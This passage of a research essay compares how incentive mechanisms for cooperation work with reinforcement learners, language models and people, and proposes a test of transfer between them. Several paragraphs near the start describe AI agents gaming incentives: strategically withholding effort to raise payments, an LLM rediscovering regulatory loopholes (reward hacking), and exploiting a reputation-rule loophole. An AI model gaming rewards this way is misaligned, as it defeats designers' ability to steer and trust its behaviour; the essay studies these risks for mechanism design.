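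The factor dθᵢ/dη is zero for a deployed language model, as it is for Melting Pot's frozen players, even though a payment can completely change the model's behaviour. A designer could instead find the threshold by trial. If the threshold lies between 0 and 2, halving the range five times locates it to within about 0.06. Provided the agents respond consistently, this would take five short tests, whereas LIO needed thousands of episodes.

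Some language-model agents help a partner even when they understand that doing so reduces their reward. Claude Fable 5 understood the payoffs in every comprehension check but still helped in 98 per cent of the cases where helping reduced its reward. Its explanations sometimes mentioned the loss and put the partner's safety first. In the full version of the game, where it had a real partner and needed to pass on a warning, it helped in 56 per cent of episodes when it lost no reward by helping, 6 per cent when it lost 0.15 and none when it lost 0.40. An incentive payment calibrated in one version would have been useless in the other.

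Language models may also anticipate how the mechanism will adjust. Suppose a designer pays 1.5 for pulling a lever that carries a penalty of 1, and raises the payment by 0.2 whenever the agent stops. An agent that refuses for one episode loses 0.5, but gains 2 if the higher payment then lasts for ten episodes. A reinforcement learner could discover this strategy only by accident, but an agent that has read the rule, or noticed the pattern in its notes, could plan it. The designer could prevent this by fixing the payment in advance, but would then lose the ability to learn.

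Reading the rule also makes it easier to look for loopholes. For *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues wrote 32 simulations based on real regulations, leaving in loopholes that legislators or regulators had later closed. They trained Qwen3-30B to score well under these rules, without asking it to find loopholes, and it rediscovered 61 per cent of the closed ones. Repeated prompting and sampling without training still found 43 to 54 per cent. Each time the model found a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it, and the model then found subtler ones. Another language model judged the consequences of each plan, so some of these strategies might fail in practice. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) reports a milder version of this behaviour, in which models with competing goals chose whichever reading of an ambiguous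 request suited their goals.

The reputation rule in *Gossip Agents* has a loophole. A player gains reputation whenever another player sees it beside a scarce apple without eating it, so it could stand there for the rest of the episode. With a reputation near 1, it would earn almost as much per step as if it ate an apple every step, which is far more than any player actually harvested. The reinforcement learners kept harvesting, but a language model that had read the rule might stand still instead. Rewarding players for the group's harvest would remove this incentive, but it would bring back the free-riding seen under common reward.

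Payment for results can also fail when agents find another way to produce them. When Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the prompts of Muse Spark 1.1, its teams succeeded in all episodes, up from 22 per cent, while the share of agents that paid to uncover hazards fell from 51 per cent to 0.3 per cent. In those episodes the dangerous option always had the highest visible value, so the agents had learned to avoid it without checking. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when the hazard no longer followed that pattern, and to zero when the pattern was reversed.

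## Testing whether results carry over to other players

No study described so far tests the same mechanisms with both reinforcement learners and language models. LIO's results come from grid worlds and *CoopEval*'s from one-shot games, so comparing them doesn't show whether the best mechanism for one kind of player is also the best for the other. Measuring transfer requires keeping the game and the mechanisms the same and changing only the players.

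Under the strictest test, a result carries over only if the mechanism raises the collective return by the same amount for reinforcement learners and language models. Someone choosing between mechanisms only needs to know whether they rank in the same order for both kinds of player. A mechanism that doubles the return of reinforcement learners but adds only a tenth to that of language models may still be the best choice for both.

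The closest completed tests replaced simulated players with people. Researchers trained a mechanism in simulation and then ran it with paid participants.

### From simulated players to people

*The AI Economist* (2020) reports an early test, which used the simulated market economy described earlier. The tax designer trained on reinforcement learners that used no human data. On productivity multiplied by equality, it scored 16 per cent higher than the Saez formula, a well-known method from tax theory. The researchers then tested one fixed schedule from their trained designers on groups of four people. This schedule had roughly matched the Saez taxes in simulation. Over 51 episodes with 58 participants, it again did about as well as the Saez taxes, and significantly better than no taxes.

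However, the game had also changed. People could not trade, because the researchers found no trading interface that was usable enough. People also produced less, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three. Participants also blocked one another from reaching resources, which the simulated agents had not learned to do.

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, kept the game the same and used simulated players, which were neural networks that imitated how people had contributed and voted in earlier games. In each of ten rounds, four players decide how many of their coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and the mechanism shares it out. In most versions one player is richer, with 10 coins a round against 2 to 8 for each of the others. The mechanism learned to share out the fund in a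 way that won the simulated players' votes.

The main experiments had 4,776 participants. In the key comparisons, each group played under two mechanisms and then voted between them. In the simulation, the strongest rival to the learned mechanism had been a rule that pays players according to the share of their own coins they contribute. This rule was also the strongest rival with people. The learned mechanism won 54.5 per cent of the votes against it, compared with 60.8 per cent against payment by the amount contributed and 66.2 per cent against equal shares.

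One of the experiments, with 736 people, tested how much the choice of simulated players in training affects the mechanism. The researchers trained a second mechanism in the same way, except that its simulated players learned to maximise their own returns. Only 42.8 per cent of participants preferred it to the mechanism trained on imitations of people. It had learned to pay mainly the three poorer players, who form a majority, but the rich player soon stopped contributing and even the poorer players lost out. The two mechanisms did about equally well when all four players received the same number of coins, so reward-maximising learners were an adequate substitute for people only in that version of the game.

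McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, tested a planner that recommends changes to a network of sixteen players rather than paying them. In each round, a player either defects or spends 0.05 per neighbour to give each neighbour 0.10, and the planner recommends links to make or break. A formula set each simulated player's probability of cooperating, based mostly on how many of its neighbours had cooperated. The researchers fitted the formula to the play of people in the comparison groups.

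The study had 1,392 participants. Cooperation began at about 70 per cent. After 15 rounds, it was 77.7 per cent with the learned planner, 61.2 per cent with a rule that grouped cooperators together, 57.0 per cent with random recommendations and 42.8 per cent when the network never changed. These results confirm that the planner worked both in simulation and with people. They are weaker evidence that the simulation could have ranked all four planners correctly, since the study was not designed to test that.

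### A shared pool and 4,952 people

The most thorough test is by Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*. Its game resembles Harvest in that a shared resource runs out if players take too much. A pool holds up to 200 units. In each round the mechanism offers units to four players, who decide how much to return and earn only what they keep. The pool gains 1.4 units for each unit returned, so it can last indefinitely if players return about 71 per cent (1/1.4) of what they receive.

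The researchers recorded 537 games in which people played under random allocation, hand-written rules or an early learned mechanism. They then trained neural networks to predict how much a person would return, given the four current offers, the four previous returns and the size of the pool. The networks also had a memory of the game so far. Four of these networks served as players while the mechanism learned to maximise the total that players kept over 40 rounds.

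The first experiment compared the learned mechanism with three fixed rules: equal shares, shares in proportion to what each player had last returned, and an even mix of the two. With 40 groups of people per mechanism, total earnings, inequality and how long the pool lasted closely matched the simulation. Under proportional shares, 60 per cent of games lasted all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still taking part, because a player who once returned nothing received nothing from then on. Under the learned mechanism, 65 per cent of games lasted all 40 rounds, more than half of them with all four players still taking part. It also cut off players who returned nothing, but usually only for a few rounds. Total earnings were about 150 per cent higher than under proportional shares.

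The second experiment was a harder test of the simulation because it included a rule that none of the imitated people had played under. The researchers had studied the learned mechanism and written a simple version of it, in which each player's offer is

*w* · (equal share) + (1 − *w*) · (proportional share), with *w* = (*R*/200)²².

*R* is the size of the pool. When the pool is full, *w* is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. At 190 units *w* is about 0.32, at 180 it is 0.10, and below that the rule is almost purely proportional. As the simulation predicted, players earned about as much under this rule as under the learned mechanism. In the third experiment, players earned more in total under a retrained mechanism than under the simple rule, but their earnings were less equal, again roughly as predicted.

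The imitations could not predict which mechanism people would like because they only chose how much to return. People clearly preferred the simple rule and rated it fairer and easier to understand. Part of this preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the simple rule worked but described only the aim of the learned mechanism.

### Why this does not settle the matter for AI agents

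In the last three studies, the researchers fitted the simulated players to human data from the same game, so the simulations resembled the people who later played. LIO, Incentive Designer and IQ-Flow trained with reinforcement learners that were not fitted to the behaviour of any other kind of agent. Success with people therefore shows that a mechanism can transfer when the simulation is accurate, but most tests in Cleanup and Harvest give no reason to think that their simulated players behave like language models.

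A mechanism may also rely on human motives that AI agents lack. In the networks studied by McKee and colleagues, people came to cooperate more even though defectors earned more than cooperators. The researchers suggest that fairness and conformity played a part. An agent trained only on its own reward would presumably have learned to defect.

A designer could record language models at play and train imitations of them, as Koster and colleagues did with people in the shared-pool game. But the imitations would become outdated whenever the agents' owners switched to a new model. The imitations also can't reveal a strategy that isn't in the records. In the 2025 study's fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row, and earnings under the learned mechanism rose from the first game to the third. This result is reassuring, but it covers only about 80 rounds, and agents that run for months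 would have far longer to look for weaknesses in the mechanism.

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares people and reinforcement learners in Cleanup. In the study, 120 people played in groups of five. When players could recognise one another and see how much each had cleaned, they cleaned more and earned more than when everyone else looked the same. Reinforcement learners showed the same difference after the researchers gave them a concern for reputation, in the form of a penalty for cleaning less than the group's average and a penalty about a fifteenth as large for cleaning more.

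This agreement partly follows from the design, because the anonymous condition corrupts the information the learners use to compute the penalty. It is more impressive that both people and learners took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories, since nothing in the penalty required this. The researchers also argue, but did not test, that anonymity would make no difference to most earlier designs, including learners designed to simulate guilt about being ahead and agents that sign contracts. If they are right, a tester who used those designs to predict the effect of hiding players' identities would have predicted no effect.

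### Designing the missing test

The missing test is to run the same mechanisms with reinforcement learners and with several language models, then compare the rankings of the mechanisms. LIO's two-player Cleanup is a good place to start because three learned mechanisms have already run on it and a 50-step episode takes only 100 decisions. Harvest should come next, since it tests restraint.

The language models and the reinforcement learners need the same map, the same rewards and the same information about payments. If the language models are told that cleaning earns 1.5 while the reinforcement learners have to discover it, a difference in the rankings could come from that extra information. Researchers can check for this by running the language models twice, once with the payment rule in the prompt and once with only a running score.

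Keeping the players the same from one mechanism to the next is harder. As *CoopEval* points out, researchers have to build a reinforcement learner for a particular mechanism, so it is unclear what "the same" learner would be under a different one. An agent that can sign contracts, for example, needs actions that other agents don't have. Language models avoid this problem because they can read any set of rules. The simplest solution is to test only mechanisms that add or move reward and leave the available actions alone. Eight would fit this description:

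- no incentives
- common reward
- reward exchange in which players give away less than half
- a fixed payment for cleaning that is slightly too small
- a fixed payment that is large enough
- frozen versions of LIO, Incentive Designer and IQ-Flow

The amount of practice can't be the same for both kinds of player, so it is fairer to score each group once its behaviour has settled and to report how long that took. The tester should rank the mechanisms by collective return before and after deducting payments, because the two rankings may differ.

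With four language models and five runs per mechanism, the test needs 160 runs. At ten episodes each, these runs take 160,000 model calls. The same number of runs in OpenSocialJax's five-player Cleanup would take 1.6 million calls.

### How many mechanisms a ranking needs

A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Spearman's version is

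1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of mechanisms and *d* is the difference between a mechanism's two ranks. Here is an invented result with five mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Rank with reinforcement learners | Rank with a language model | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mechanism | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hand-set payment | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward exchange | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Common reward | 4 | 4 | 0 |
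| No incentives | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. With only five mechanisms, a correlation this high could still be due to chance. Of the 120 possible orders, one matches the first ranking exactly and four differ from it by one swap of neighbours, so a random order would agree at least this well 5 times in 120. Counting equally strong disagreement as well gives 10 in 120, a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.08. Only a perfect match, with a *p*-value of 2/120 or about 0.02, would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

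| Mechanisms | Possible orders | Lowest correlation with *p* below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | None |
| 5 | 120 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.65 |

With four mechanisms, as in the first shared-pool experiment, even a perfect match has a *p*-value of 0.08. Testing more language models doesn't lower that value, because the sample size for the correlation is the number of mechanisms. The first shared-pool experiment's evidence for transfer is instead how closely the simulation predicted earnings and inequality.

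Noise also lowers the correlation. Suppose repeating the whole test with new runs gives rankings that correlate at 0.8 for reinforcement learners and 0.6 for a language model. Even if the true orders were identical, the correlation between the two players' rankings would be only about √(0.8 × 0.6), or 0.69, which is below the 0.74 needed with eight mechanisms. A tester should therefore measure how well each kind of player's rankings correlate across repeated tests before concluding that a mechanism fails to transfer.

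In the invented example, the rankings differ only in which mechanism comes first, but swapping the bottom two would also have given 0.9. The report should also state how much return a designer would lose with the language model by choosing the mechanism that ranked first with the reinforcement learners.

### What auctions show about rankings

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison between people and language models. It ranks auction formats by how far bids strayed from the theoretical best, using published results for people and new simulations for five models. The models are old and the ranking measures bidders' errors, not how well the auctions worked, but the method would suit incentive mechanisms.

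GPT-4o's errors differed from people's in size and often in direction. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people mostly bid too much and GPT-4o mostly bid too little. The order of the five formats matched more closely, with GPT-4o and people agreeing on 8 of the 10 pairs (Kendall's tau = 0.60).

Resampling the bids and the human benchmarks never turned this correlation negative, so measurement error is unlikely to explain it. But 14 of the 120 possible orders of the five formats would agree with people at least as well (two-sided *p* = 0.23), so five formats are again too few to rule out chance.

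Results from the other models show that transfer depends on the player. For Llama-3-8B, a small model, the ranking of three formats was exactly reversed. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, bid so close to the theoretical best in those three formats that it made too few errors to rank them. In the two formats with a rising price, it stated the right strategy but never completed the bidding. A test of incentive mechanisms needs a rule, set in advance, for scoring a model that explains the best move but doesn't make it.

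### Are small games useful predictors?

Small games make it easier to find out why a mechanism fails. Koster and colleagues (2022) changed only the simulated players and could trace the resulting failure to one player who stopped contributing. In an economy with hundreds of agents, the cause would have been much harder to find. Testing in a small game also takes little computing time. A 7×7 grid can reveal that a mechanism rewards cleaning shots that miss, and more capable agents would probably exploit that mistake at least as much.

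Small games can also lead to better rules even if they predict scores badly. McKee and colleagues wrote their planner's strategy as a simple table of probabilities, which supported cooperation about as well as the original in a further 224 people. The simple rule for the shared pool arose the same way. Researchers can test such rules directly on language models without assuming that the first players represented those models well.

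The objection to small games is that their results depend on the learner, which also weakens the argument for using them to reject bad mechanisms with little compute. A tester might reject a good rule that pays players to clean only because the first players never tried cleaning. A failure probably carries over to other players when the rule pays for the wrong thing, but it carries over much less reliably when the first players didn't explore enough.

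GPT-5-mini's bids suggest that capable agents' behaviour can also be predicted by calculating the best strategy. This method has limits even in auctions. When all bidders were guessing the value of the same item, so that the winner tended to be whoever had overestimated it most, the model's bids were off by 30 per cent under first-price rules and 15 per cent under second-price rules. A full Harvest map is too complicated for such a calculation, so the only way to learn how language models would respond to a mechanism there is to run it with them.
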